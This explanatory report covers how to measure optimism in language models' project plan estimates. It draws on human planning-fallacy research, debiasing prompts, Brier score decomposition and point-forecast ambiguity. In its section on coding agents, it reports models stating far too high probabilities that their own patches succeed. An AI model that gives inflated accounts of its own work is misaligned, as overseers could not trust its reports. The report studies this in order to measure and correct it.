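# Measuring optimism in language model plans before the outcomes are known

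## Why plan estimates are hard to check

When a language model writes a plan for a project, it usually includes plan estimates, which are figures for how long the work will take, what it will cost, what it will bring in and how likely it is to succeed. Human planners tend to underestimate durations and costs and overestimate benefits and chances of success. Optimism here means this systematic error. People try to reduce it in a model's plans with debiasing methods, which are prompts or procedures such as "take the outside view" or "imagine that the project has failed". Testing whether a method works requires comparing the estimates with what happened, but most plans either have not been carried out yet or never will be.

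A company of three people might ask a model to plan the launch of a small booking app for hairdressers. The model returns a twelve-week schedule and a budget of $40,000, and estimates an 80% chance of success, defined as 200 paying customers within three months of launch. Before anyone can score those figures, the company has to adopt the plan, follow it, finish the work and record the result.

Most plans are never adopted. If a plan estimates twelve weeks to launch but the company shelves the idea, or if a researcher requested the plan as a test item with no company behind it, there is no launch date to compare with the estimate. Adoption also affects which estimates can be checked. If a company goes ahead only with projects that look quick and cheap, only the most optimistic estimates will have outcomes.

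A plan's estimate is hard to check when the team changes the plan. If a team drops online payments in week five to save time and launches in week twelve, the model's twelve-week estimate looks exact, even though it was for a bigger app. An estimate can also affect how long the work takes. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) gave students a computer assignment that took about an hour, due in either one week or two. Students with the one-week deadline finished after 4.3 days on average, and those with two weeks finished after 9.1. A manager who turns the model's estimate into a deadline may therefore help make it accurate.

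Abandoned projects have no completion time, and an average that leaves them out makes the planners look more accurate than they were. Buehler and colleagues had this problem even with undergraduate theses. Four of the 37 students in their survey had still not submitted when the researchers closed the records two semesters later, so the average delay covers only the other 33. Checking an estimate also requires someone to record the result beside it, using the same definition of "launch" and the same list of costs. If two of the founders never log their hours, nobody can check the $40,000 estimate.

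The 80% is the hardest figure to check. A single launch cannot show whether it is right or wrong, because a plan with an 80% chance of success still fails one time in five. Checking the figure requires the outcomes of many plans with similar probabilities. For the hairdressers' app, the customer count won't be known until about six months after the model wrote the plan, and by then the vendor may well have replaced the model.

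### The planning fallacy

Research on people is the reason to suspect optimism in plan estimates. In *Intuitive Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1977) used "planning fallacy" to describe a tendency they saw in scientists and writers to underestimate how long a project will take, even after long experience of missing their own schedules. They wrote that wishful thinking explains some of this, but that the error often persists even when underestimating carries a penalty.

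Kahneman and Tversky explain optimistic plans by distinguishing two kinds of information. Singular information concerns the case at hand (this app, this team), and distributional information concerns how similar cases turned out. Planners who take the internal approach use the singular information. They list the steps, estimate how long each will take and add up the times. But a building is finished on time only if the materials arrive, nobody strikes and the weather holds. Each disturbance is unlikely, yet the chance of at least one may be large. With ten independent disturbances at 5% each, it is about 40%. Planners who allow for this usually add too little time because they stay close to their original estimate. Planners who take the external approach start from how long similar projects usually take, without listing possible disturbances.

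Buehler and colleagues measured the effect in thesis students, who predicted on average that they would submit in 33.9 days but took 55.5. Fewer than a third submitted by the date they had given as their best estimate. When the researchers asked for a prediction that assumed everything went as poorly as it possibly could, the average rose to 48.6 days, and fewer than half of the students met even that. In another study, students thought aloud while predicting when they would finish a piece of coursework. About 74% of their thoughts concerned how the task would unfold, and 7% concerned past experience. This fits the internal approach, although the researchers found no link between what students thought about and how accurate their predictions were.

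Observers can also misjudge how long someone else's task will take. Buehler and colleagues matched 41 students who had a computer assignment to do with observers, who knew the deadline and the student's own prediction. Some observers also read the student's thoughts about the task, some read the student's record with earlier assignments, and some read both. The students predicted 5.5 days and the observers predicted 8.5. The assignment took 6.8, so the observers overestimated by slightly more than the students underestimated. Observers cited the student's history far more often than the students did (48% against 2.4%), but history cannot fully explain their longer predictions, since observers who saw only the student's thoughts and plans still predicted 8.0 days.

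This actor-observer difference has limits. In *Crowds Believe in You*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) studied 6,150 markets in which users asked about their own futures ("Will I finish my thesis draft by Friday?") on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on questions. The outcomes came true 4.4 percentage points less often than the final prices implied, compared with 0.9 points for markets about outside events. This larger gap appeared even when the person who asked never traded, so the observers themselves were too hopeful. The goals were yes-or-no, and the bettors were often strangers who knew little about the person beyond the stated goal, which may be why the laboratory result did not carry over.

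A language model fits neither role neatly. Like the person doing the task, it works out the steps in detail, but someone else will carry them out. The human findings therefore give a reason to look for optimism in models' plans, but they cannot establish that it is there. The direct evidence on models is mixed. Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, asked models how long their own tasks would take and found estimates four to seven times too long, with models predicting minutes for work that took seconds. *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2026) reports that biased messages from a user strengthened the planning fallacy in several of the eight models it covers. In Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, the planning fallacy was the only bias to show a statistically significant increase.

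Later work extended the term beyond completion times. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) also applies it to costs, risks and benefits, and distinguishes it from strategic misrepresentation, in which planners knowingly understate costs to win funding. Both produce the same low cost estimate, and a model trained on project proposals could plausibly reproduce either.

### What the debiasing methods ask a model to do

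"Outside view" is the later name for the external approach. Flyvbjerg retells Kahneman's story of a team that was writing a school curriculum in Israel. The team, which included an expert in curriculum development, guessed that it needed 18 to 30 months. When asked how similar teams had fared, the expert recalled that about 40% had given up and the others had taken seven to ten years. The team finished eight years later. Outside-view prompting puts the same question to a model. A prompt in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) has the model start with "the historical frequency of similar events" and then adjust for the particular case. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a set of environments for training and testing forecasting agents, contains a similar instruction to "set the outside view first". The wording of such prompts may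 matter. In a further experiment by Buehler and colleagues, students who only recalled past assignments predicted 5.3 days, about the same as the 5.5 days predicted by students who recalled nothing. Students who also had to work out when they would finish if they kept to their usual pattern, and describe how that might happen, predicted 7.0 days.

A model that follows an outside-view prompt may take its frequency from memory. Reference class forecasting calls for data. In Flyvbjerg's version, the forecaster picks a class of similar past projects, establishes how their outcomes were distributed, and places the new project in that distribution. The class must be broad enough for statistics and narrow enough for a fair comparison. Kahneman and Tversky's older version has five steps, because the forecaster also makes an intuitive guess and judges how predictable such outcomes are, before pulling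 the guess towards the class average:

corrected estimate = class average + ρ × (intuitive guess − class average)

Here ρ is the correlation between predictions and outcomes, 0 if the predictions are worthless and 1 if they are perfect. In Kahneman and Tversky's example, an editor expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, books of its type average 4,000, and ρ is 0.6, so the corrected estimate is 8,800. If apps like the hairdressers' one took 20 weeks on average and ρ were 0.5, the model's estimate of 12 weeks would rise to 16. Kahneman and Tversky warned that nobody had yet evaluated their procedures systematically.

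Klein (2007), in *Performing a Project Premortem*, describes a premortem in which the leader tells a team, before work begins, that the project has failed spectacularly. Everyone spends a few minutes writing down reasons for the failure, the members read them out one at a time, and the project manager later uses the list to strengthen the plan. Using a premortem to debias estimates requires another step, in which the model revises its figures in light of the reasons it has listed. Some versions for models also change the starting point. The prompt in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026) has the model imagine that the consensus forecast proved badly wrong, once because it was too high and once because it was too low. This version can push an estimate either way, whereas Klein's produces only reasons for pessimism.

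### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

Suppose the outcomes were known. Ten companies carry out ten launch plans, and six succeed. Three hypothetical models had each produced a probability of success for every plan.

| Stated probabilities | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 80% for all ten plans | 0.28 |
| 60% for all ten plans | 0.24 |
| 90% for the six that succeed, 70% for the four that fail | 0.20 |

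Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. A model that assigns 60% to every plan is perfectly calibrated if 60% of the plans succeed, but its estimates don't help an investor choose among them. Discrimination is the ability to assign higher probabilities to plans that succeed than to plans that fail. A model that assigns 90% to every plan that succeeds and 70% to every plan that fails discriminates perfectly, but it is badly calibrated because none of the plans it rated at 70% succeed.

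Calibration and the ability to tell successes from failures also differ in real data. In one of their studies, Buehler and colleagues asked students how sure they were of finishing academic projects by the time they had predicted. The students were poorly calibrated: they were 74% sure on average but finished 37% of the projects in time. Yet the surer students did succeed somewhat more often. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found the same combination in language models that predicted their own success on tasks. All the models were overconfident, but most still told successes from failures better than chance. Chen and colleagues found that the Manifold prices, by contrast, mainly failed to separate successes from failures, so correcting their general level improved later forecasts by only 1.5%.

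The Brier score in the table reflects both properties. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with success coded as 1 and failure as 0:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

N is the number of plans, pᵢ the probability stated for plan i, and oᵢ its outcome. A lower score is better. For the model that assigns 80% to every plan, each of the six successes adds (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and each of the four failures adds (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64, for an average of 0.28. A score like this needs a baseline for comparison. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) compares models with a forecast that assigns the overall frequency to every question, regardless of content. In the example, this baseline assigns 60% to every plan and scores 0.24.

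The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for success and 0 for failure, so lower scores are better. It is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes a launch has a 60% chance of success, stating 60% gives an expected score of 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24, while stating either 80% or 40% gives 0.28. In general, stating a probability p gives an expected score of 0.24 + (p − 0.6)², which is lowest when p is 0.6. Scoring by the absolute difference instead would give an expected penalty of 0.48 for stating 60% and 0.40 for stating 100%, so the forecaster would do better by claiming certainty. That rule would reward a model for being optimistic about any plan that is more likely than not to succeed.

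### Five substitutes for the missing outcome

All of these measures need the outcome oᵢ, which the hairdressers' app doesn't have. Evaluators therefore use a proxy for the plan's own result. Records of past projects supply the results of similar projects that other people have finished. Resolved forecasting questions supply known answers to other questions on which the model also had to state a probability. Short executable tasks replace the twelve-week project with work that an AI agent can attempt at once, so that the result comes within minutes or hours of the estimate. Expert panels use the judgement of people who know the field. Internal consistency checks compare the model's estimate with its own other answers, for instance by testing whether it gives the app a better chance of launching within twelve weeks than within sixteen.

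## What it means for an estimate to be optimistic

Whichever proxy an evaluator uses, the result will rarely match the plan's estimate exactly, and only some of the mismatches are optimism. For a duration or a cost, the signed error is the outcome minus the estimate. For a benefit or a probability of success, it is the estimate minus the outcome. A positive error therefore always means that the estimate was too favourable, and optimism is a positive average error over many plans. The hypothetical model that gave all ten launch plans an 80% chance of success, when six succeeded, was optimistic by 80 − 60 = 20 percentage points.

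Unsigned error measures the size of the misses but not their direction. If one project takes 10% less time than predicted and another takes 10% more, the average unsigned error is 10% and the average signed error is zero. In *Time Predictions*, Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen (2018) reviewed studies of how well people predict how long tasks will take. The typical unsigned error was 20–30%, but across all tasks and projects they found no general tendency to predict too little or too much time. A debiasing method could remove all the optimism from a set of estimates and still leave most of them far from the outcome.

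Overconfidence is a different fault, which for a duration means giving too narrow a range. An estimate of 9 to 11 weeks for work that could easily take 5 or 20 is overconfident, even if its midpoint of 10 weeks is exactly right. In an experiment that Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen describe, students gave best and worst cases for programming tasks. These ranges should have contained 98% of the actual times but contained only 57%. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures the two faults separately in AI agents, which are models that carry out a task over many steps. It counts how often an agent underestimates the budget it still needs and how often the true figure falls inside the range the agent gave.

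A probability is overconfident when it is too close to 0 or 1. A model that gives plans a 10% chance of success when 30% succeed is both overconfident and pessimistic. Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, point out that the usual calibration scores don't show the direction of the error, since a model whose probabilities are off by five points on average could be optimistic, pessimistic or neither. A model can also be pessimistic about one figure and optimistic about another, for instance by overestimating both its run time and its chance of success, so each figure needs its own score.

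The tone of a plan is poor evidence of optimism. A plan that calls the hairdressers' app "an exciting opportunity" may allow twenty weeks for it, while one that lists grim risks may estimate seven weeks. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen report that even among people, an optimistic personality has little or no relation to overoptimistic time predictions. If raters judge optimism by the prose, they may conclude that a prompt reduced it when the prompt changed only the adjectives.

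### Several right answers to the same question

Suppose a company asks a model how long it will take to move a web shop to a new payment provider, and that the durations of such projects follow a lognormal distribution, meaning their logarithms follow a bell curve. Most of these projects are fairly short, and a few take very long. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen argue that nearly all durations have this lopsided shape. A job can't take less than zero time but has hardly any upper limit, and a delayed project has more time to run into further delays.

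If the median is 10 weeks and the standard deviation of the logarithm is 0.6, the other common summaries are:

mode = 10 × exp(−0.6²) ≈ 7.0 weeks

mean = 10 × exp(0.6² / 2) ≈ 12.0 weeks

80th percentile = 10 × exp(0.84 × 0.6) ≈ 16.6 weeks

| Summary | Weeks | Chance of finishing by then | Error measure for which it is the best answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mode (most likely duration) | 7.0 | 27% | None that works in general |
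| Median | 10.0 | 50% | Absolute error |
| Mean | 12.0 | 62% | Squared error |
| 80th percentile | 16.6 | 80% | Absolute error, with underestimates weighted four times as heavily |

A reply of "7 weeks" is correct if the model was asked for the most likely duration. If it was asked for the median, which is 10 weeks, the reply is three weeks too optimistic, because nearly three-quarters of such projects take longer than 7 weeks. If it was asked for the mean, which is 12 weeks, the reply is five weeks too optimistic. The evaluator can't tell whether the reply is optimistic without knowing which of these the model was asked for.

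Even professionals mean different things when they estimate how long a task will take. In *Communication of software cost estimates*, Jørgensen (2014) asked 423 software developers to estimate four tasks and then choose the description closest to what they had meant. Of these, 37% meant the time they would need if they met no problems, or no major ones. Another 27% meant the most likely time, 5% the median and 9% a figure they were unlikely to exceed. The remaining 22% found the meaning hard to pin down or meant something else. Answers varied widely even within a single company. Language models learn from text by people like these, so an unexplained "7 weeks" from a model may have no fixed meaning either.

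Economists have tried to work out after the fact whether forecasters' single figures were means, medians or modes. Dimitriadis, Patton and Schmidt (2019), in *Testing Forecast Rationality for Measures of Central Tendency*, found that people's forecasts of their own income made most sense as modes, while the Greenbook forecasts of US GDP made most sense as means or something close. A test based on the wrong summary could find bias in a rational forecaster. Engelberg, Manski and Williams (2009), in *Comparing the Point Predictions and Subjective Probability Distributions of Professional Forecasters*, had better data because the forecasters they studied gave both a single figure and a full distribution. Most of the single figures lay close to the centre of the forecaster's own distribution. Those that differed tended to give a more favourable view of the economy than the forecaster's own mean,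 median or mode. In the payment example, a reply below 7 weeks would be optimistic whether it was meant as a mean, median or mode.

*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) argues that it is not meaningful to ask for a single-figure forecast without specifying what it should represent, and then score it with an arbitrary error measure. The evaluator must either tell forecasters in advance how they will be scored, or ask for a specific summary, such as the mean or median, and use an error measure for which that summary is the best answer.

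He demonstrates the problem with three simulated forecasters of a volatile asset price. One knows the process that generates the price and forecasts its true mean each day, an "optimist" always forecasts 5, and a "pessimist" always forecasts 0.05. Over 100,000 forecasts, the informed forecaster has the lowest squared error, but the pessimist has a lower absolute error (0.96 against 0.97), and the optimist has a lower error as a fraction of the forecast (0.87 against 0.97). The informed forecaster loses on these two measures because the mean is not the best forecast for either. When she gives the best forecast for each measure, she has the lowest error on all of them.

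Percentage errors are especially likely to mislead anyone studying optimism, because a common measure, the unsigned error divided by the actual outcome, favors low estimates. For the payment project, Gneiting's formula puts the best answer on this measure at about 7 weeks, so a forecaster who wanted a good score would understate the median by three weeks. Jørgensen's *A Critique of How We Measure and Interpret the Accuracy of Software Development Effort Estimation* gives the example of a team that estimates 1,000 hours. If the work takes 3,000 hours, the error is 67%, but if it takes only 590, the error is 69%, so the estimate that led to a threefold overrun is scored as more accurate.

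The mode causes a different difficulty. Gneiting did not know whether any error measure has the mode as its best answer in general. A later paper by Heinrich, cited in *On the Indirect Elicitability of the Mode and Modal Interval* (2018), answers no in its title, "The mode functional is not elicitable". An evaluator who plans to score the replies therefore does better to ask for a median or another percentile than for the most likely duration, even though that is a natural thing to ask.

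### What the figure refers to

Even a clearly labelled median may either assume that the company follows the plan or allow for the chance that the company won't. Suppose 60% of teams follow a certain plan and 80% of those succeed, while only 30% of the other teams succeed. The chance of success is 80% if a team follows the plan, and 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 60% if we don't know whether it will. A model that states 80% is right about the first probability but 20 percentage points too optimistic about the second.

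When teams abandon plans that are going badly, the plans they follow to the end are mostly the ones that went well. Checking conditional estimates against only those plans will hide optimism. An evaluator can avoid this by setting conditions only on how a plan starts, such as two developers and a budget of $40,000, and counting whatever happens afterwards. "If there are no major problems" is a bad condition because it excludes the events that make most estimates too low.

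The duration also depends on who does the work. An estimate of two days to write the help pages may be fair for a founder but far too long for an agent that drafts them in ten minutes. Lin and colleagues avoid this problem by asking each agent about the rest of its own run. Plans for a business usually mix work by people and software. If the agent drafts the pages in ten minutes and the founder takes four days to get round to an hour's review, the step takes ten minutes of run time, an hour of human work and four days on the calendar. An estimate of one day would be pessimistic as a measure of working time but optimistic as a measure of calendar time, so the evaluator has to specify who does the work and which kind of time is being estimated.

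A plan can also be optimistic because of what it leaves out. The plan for the hairdressers' app might allow three weeks for design, six for programming and three for testing, all of them fair. But suppose it omits the app store's review and the transfer of the salons' existing bookings, which together take another three weeks. Every step estimate is right, and the twelve-week total is still three weeks too low. A rater who checked the plan line by line would find no optimism in it. (Adding up fair step estimates can also go wrong for purely statistical reasons.)

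Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen think forgotten work helps explain why large projects overrun more than small ones. In the software studies they reviewed, predictions for small tasks were unbiased or too high, while projects of at least 100 work hours had a median overrun of about 20%. A debiasing prompt that lengthens every listed step may bring the total closer to the actual figure without finding the missing work, so the company would still discover the booking transfer in week eleven.

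An evaluator who has fixed a project's end point beforehand can tell whether a step missing from the plan was omitted or lies outside the project. Suppose a plan for an app doesn't include advertising. If the project ends when the app appears in the store, advertising is outside its scope. But if the project ends when 200 customers have paid, the company probably can't get there without advertising, so the omission makes the plan optimistic.

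Finally, a figure may be a target or a commitment. In *Software Effort Estimation Terminology*, Grimstad, Jørgensen and Moløkken-Østvold reviewed textbooks and research papers and found that they often used "effort estimate" without explaining whether it meant the most likely, the planned or the budgeted effort. These figures can differ for good reasons. Some organisations plan with the median and budget with the 85th percentile, so that the budget is enough 85% of the time. Such a budget looks pessimistic if it is scored as a median.

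Optimism is harder to identify when the prompt to a language model contains a deadline. If a founder writes "we have to launch by 1 June, how long will it take?" and the model returns a schedule that ends on 1 June, it may have predicted that date or merely worked backwards from it. Asking separately for the probability of launching by 1 June helps to distinguish the two. If the model gives a 30% chance, the schedule is an ambitious target, and the model's forecast is more cautious.

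### When criticism changes the plan

Suppose a critic tells the model that 12 weeks is too optimistic for the hairdressers' app, and the model removes online payments from the plan but keeps the launch date. If the median duration is 16 weeks for the full app and 12 weeks for the smaller one, the estimate was four weeks too low before the change and is right after it. By the definition above, the plan's estimate is now less optimistic.

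If a model responds to criticism by cutting the scope of its plan, and then estimates 12 weeks for the smaller plan, the new estimate may be more realistic only because there is less work to do. To find out whether the model has become better at estimating, the evaluator has to keep the work the same, for example by giving the smaller plan to the same model in a new conversation that doesn't mention the criticism. If the model estimates 9 weeks there, the criticism raised its estimate for the same work by 3 weeks. If it estimates 12, the cut in scope explains the whole improvement.

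The evaluator should also check the plan's other estimates. An app without online payments may attract fewer salons. If the model still gives it an 80% chance of reaching 200 paying customers, some of the optimism may have moved from the schedule to the benefits. Cutting scope can still be the right advice for a company with a fixed budget. But to compare debiasing methods, the evaluator should apply each one to the same unchanged plan, and if a method rewrites plans, test separately whether the new plan is better.

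Teams may also cut work mid-project to fit an estimate. Evaluators can adjust the recorded hours for whatever the team left out, but Jørgensen warns in his critique that such corrections rarely remove the problem completely.

### Wording the question

For two raters to score the same quantity, the question has to settle all of this before the model answers. For a duration, an evaluator could write:

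> [Executor] will start this project on [date] with [staff and budget]. The project is finished when [observable event, with the features that must work]. After how many calendar weeks from the start do you think the project is as likely to be finished as not? Include all required work, even if the plan does not list it, and allow for delays, changes to the plan, and the possibility that the project never finishes. Treat any deadline in the plan as a target and give your own prediction.

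For success, the matching question is "What is the probability that [measurable result] will be true on [date]? Count an abandoned project as a failure."

The duration question uses a median partly because some projects are abandoned. A rater can't include an abandoned project in an average, but can count it as taking longer than the stated median. If the medians are right, about half of all projects will take longer than their stated median or never finish. If 70 out of 100 do, the estimates were probably optimistic.

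The raters can also measure the size of the error, which that count leaves out, by dividing each project's actual duration by its estimate, treating abandoned projects as infinitely long, and taking the median ratio. A median of 1.25 means the middle project took 25% longer than estimated. The median is finite as long as more than half of the projects finish.

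## Why a more pessimistic estimate is not a more accurate one

Suppose an evaluator asks a model for the chance of success of ten launch plans, first plainly and then with an instruction to take the outside view. The average probability falls from 80% to 60%. None of the plans has an outcome yet, but it is tempting to count the fall as an improvement, on this argument:

1. Language models' plan estimates are too optimistic on average.
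2. The instruction made these estimates less favourable.
3. So the instruction made these estimates more accurate.

The evaluator can verify the second premise by subtraction. The first premise is a claim about models in general and may be false of this model and these plans. The models in Garikaparthi's tests already estimated run times four to seven times too long, so a prompt that lengthened them further would have made the estimates less accurate. The conclusion doesn't follow even if both premises are true. The probabilities may have fallen too far. They may also have fallen as much for the good plans as for the bad ones, in which case they are no more useful for telling the two apart.

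### Four forecasters and ten plans

Four of the ten plans succeed. Four hypothetical forecasters had given them these probabilities:

| Forecaster | Stated probabilities | Mean | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 for all ten | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.4 for all ten | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| C | 0.1 for all ten | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| D | 0.7 for the four that succeed, 0.3 for the six that fail | 0.46 | 0.09 |

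An evaluator who saw only the means would pick C, the gloomiest. D has the second-highest mean and by far the best score.

C has overshot, since 10% is 30 percentage points below the actual success rate. Yet C still beats A, whose 80% is 40 points above it. How far a method can overshoot and still improve the score follows from the definition of the Brier score. If a method lowers every probability by the same amount d, then

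new Brier score = old Brier score − 2d × optimism + d²

where optimism is the mean stated probability minus the success rate. The score improves as long as d is less than twice the optimism, and it improves most when d equals the optimism. A could lower its probabilities by almost 80 points and still gain. Only a forecaster who gave all ten plans no chance whatever would be back at 0.40.

D is only 6 points too optimistic, so a cut of 20 points makes it too pessimistic. The same cut improves A from 0.40 to 0.28 but worsens D from 0.09 to 0.11. Whether the prompt helps therefore depends on how optimistic the model was to begin with, which the evaluator can't learn from the estimates alone.

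A method can also make estimates less accurate while correcting their average. Suppose we prompt D to start from the success rate of similar plans, and it gives every plan 40%. Its mean estimate falls from 46% to 40%, which removes its optimism, but its estimates are now identical to B's and its Brier score has risen from 0.09 to 0.24. Outside-view prompts carry this risk because a model that relies entirely on the reference class gives the same estimate for every plan in it.

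### Splitting the Brier score

A decomposition usually credited to the meteorologist Allan Murphy separates these effects. It groups the plans by stated probability and splits the score into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

reliability = (1/N) × Σ nₖ (pₖ − fₖ)²

resolution = (1/N) × Σ nₖ (fₖ − f)²

uncertainty = f × (1 − f)

Here nₖ is the number of plans in group k, pₖ the probability the forecaster gave them, fₖ the share of them that succeeded, and f the share of all N plans that succeeded. Reliability measures miscalibration, so a low value is good, despite the name. Resolution measures how much success rates differ between the groups, so a high value is good. Uncertainty depends only on the plans, so it is the same for every forecaster.

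| Forecaster | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.16 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| C | 0.09 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| D | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.09 |

C and D are equally badly calibrated. The whole difference between them is resolution.

A uniform shift changes each group's estimate but leaves the same plans in the group. Resolution therefore does not change, and any change in the Brier score comes from reliability. A method adds signal only if it moves the estimates for some plans relative to others in a way that matches their outcomes. Both kinds of change can improve the Brier score by the same amount, but only the second helps a company choose between plans.

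If a model gives 100 plans 100 different probabilities, the split puts each plan in its own group. Each group's success rate is then 0 or 1, so resolution is perfect however poor the forecasts were. Evaluators usually avoid this by grouping nearby probabilities, but chance differences remain. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) points out that two forecasting schemes compared on finite data will certainly have different components, and it derives variance estimates to help judge whether the difference is meaningful.

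*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) makes a related split. It trains versions of a language model to forecast, each rewarded with a different scoring rule, and divides each version's gain over the untrained model into reduced bias, added information and reduced random noise. The version trained on the Brier score gained most from added information, while a different version gained most from reduced bias. Two versions became noisier, which offset part of their other gains. The improvement in the overall score alone would not have shown these differences.

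### What a bug-finding prompt did to agents' forecasts

The most direct test of whether more pessimistic estimates are more accurate or just lower comes from programming, where outcomes are known quickly. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) drew 100 random tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark that requires AI agents to change existing software. The changes average 107 lines across about four files, and tests determine whether they work. Of three leading models at the time, OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex completed 35% of the tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 completed 27% and Google's Gemini 3 Pro completed 22%.

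A second agent, built on the same model as the first, estimated the probability of success at several points:

- Before the work began, it could read the task and the existing code but could not run or change anything.
- During the work, it looked at the first agent's progress after 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps.
- After the work, it reviewed the finished patch, meaning the set of changes to the code.

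In one variant of the final review, the agent was told to look for bugs before giving a probability. In this report's terms, that variant is a debiasing method and the ordinary review is the undebiased baseline.

Kaddour and colleagues measured discrimination with the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher probability than a randomly chosen failure. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. They use "overconfidence" to mean optimism as defined above.

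| Model | Before: optimism, AUROC | After: optimism, AUROC | After, looking for bugs: optimism, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | +35 points, 0.62 | +39 points, 0.58 | +26 points, 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +77 points, 0.53 | +55 points, 0.51 | +40 points, 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +37 points, 0.64 | +34 points, 0.55 | +20 points, 0.64 |

The models were far too optimistic in every measurement. Before starting, Gemini gave its tasks an average 99% chance of success and completed 22% of them. Across all models and methods, 62% of predictions for failed tasks were at least 70%, while only 11% of predictions for successful tasks were below 30%. Favouritism towards their own work doesn't seem to be the cause. In a check on 25 tasks, GPT rated its own patches 23 points above Gemini's, but Gemini also rated GPT's patches 19 points above its own, and both were too optimistic throughout.

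For all three models, the estimates made before the work separated successes from failures slightly better than the ordinary reviews of the finished patch did. The differences are within chance (for GPT, the 95% interval is 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and 0.46 to 0.70 after it), but a reviewer who has seen the patch ought to do clearly better. Kaddour and colleagues suspect that a plausible-looking patch reassures reviewers. One task required a new dark-mode setting in a web browser. The agent that had seen only the task gave it a 45% chance of success, because it doubted that anyone could find the setting's internal name without outside documentation. The reviewer found the finished logic sound and gave the patch an 82% chance, but it failed.

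During the work, Claude's estimates fell too far and became worse at separating tasks that would succeed from tasks that would fail. Its average estimate fell from 58% to 37% and then to 17%, against a success rate of 27%, so it went from 31 points too high to 10 points too low. Its AUROC dropped from 0.62 to 0.52. Between the first estimate and the last, its estimates fell more for tasks that went on to succeed (46 points) than for those that failed (38 points). GPT's average fell by 20 points while its AUROC stayed near 0.53. Only Gemini's estimates became both lower and better at separating successes from failures, with an average that fell from 87% to 67% and an AUROC that rose from 0.49 to 0.64.

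A more optimistic method can also be better at distinguishing successes from failures. Kaddour and colleagues combined the estimates made before and after the work by taking either the lower or the higher of the two. For GPT and Claude, taking the higher one was the most optimistic method of all, at 44 and 46 points above the success rate, but it had the best AUROC, at 0.68 and 0.65. Taking the lower one reduced the optimism to 29 and 26 points and gave an AUROC of 0.57 and 0.54.

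The bug-finding prompt reduced optimism in all three models, by 13 to 15 points. Kaddour and colleagues compared the average drop on tasks that succeeded with the average drop on tasks that failed. For GPT, the prompt produced a nearly uniform shift, with drops of 11 and 12 points respectively (p = 0.70), and discrimination didn't improve.

They then tried a cheaper way to get the same result, Platt scaling, which fits a curve that corrects each stated probability without changing the ranking of the plans. Applying it to GPT's ordinary reviews cut the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, from 0.42 to 0.01, while the bug-finding prompt only cut it to 0.30. The 0.01 probably makes the recalibrated forecasts look better than they are, because they don't report fitting the curve on separate tasks, and a forecaster who said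 35% every time would have scored zero. But nothing in GPT's results suggests that the bug-finding prompt added information that recalibration lacked. The bug-finding review also cost more than twice as much as the ordinary one, at $0.52 a task against $0.23.

The other two models' estimates dropped more on failures than on successes, which suggests that the drops carried some information about the outcome. Gemini's dropped by 18 points on failures and 5 on successes, and Claude's by 16 and 8. In one task, an agent had to make a library catalogue return an extra identifier, and its patch added the identifier to a list of fields. The ordinary reviewer found this reasonable and gave the patch an 85% chance of success. The bug-hunting reviewer traced the code further, saw that a later step would remove the field, and gave it 25%. The patch failed. But neither model's difference is statistically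 significant on its own (p = 0.18 for Gemini and 0.09 for Claude), and Gemini's is based on only 22 successes.

Another of the paper's arguments for the prompt is weaker. The three models' ordinary estimates before the work agreed on whether a task would succeed in 87% of cases, and only 13% of those agreements were right. With the bug-finding prompt, they agreed in 44% of cases, and 38% of those agreements were right. Kaddour and colleagues take this as evidence that the prompt brings out genuine uncertainty. But most of these tasks fail, so anything that pushes estimates below 50%, including a uniform shift, will turn some wrong predictions of success into right predictions of failure.

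This can also happen outside programming. In *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026), models judged whether one variable directly causes another and stated how confident they were. Asking Gemma-4-E4B-IT, a small Google model, to reason step by step brought its confidence closer to its accuracy on three datasets, but didn't consistently make it better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

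### When the error measure rewards low estimates

For durations and costs, the error measure can create the opposite problem by hiding that a method works. This usually happens with the mean magnitude of relative error (MMRE), which is the percentage error from the previous section averaged over many projects. If a job takes 10 weeks, an estimate of 5 weeks has an error of 0.5 and an estimate of 20 weeks has an error of 1.0, although both are wrong by a factor of two. The error of an underestimate can't exceed 1.0, which is the error of an estimate of zero weeks, but the error of an overestimate has no limit.

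The payment project has a true median of 10 weeks. If a model estimates 7 weeks for every such project, its expected MMRE is 0.45. If a debiasing prompt raises the estimate to exactly 10 weeks, the expected MMRE rises to 0.54. Judged by MMRE, the prompt makes the estimates worse, even though it removes all the optimism.

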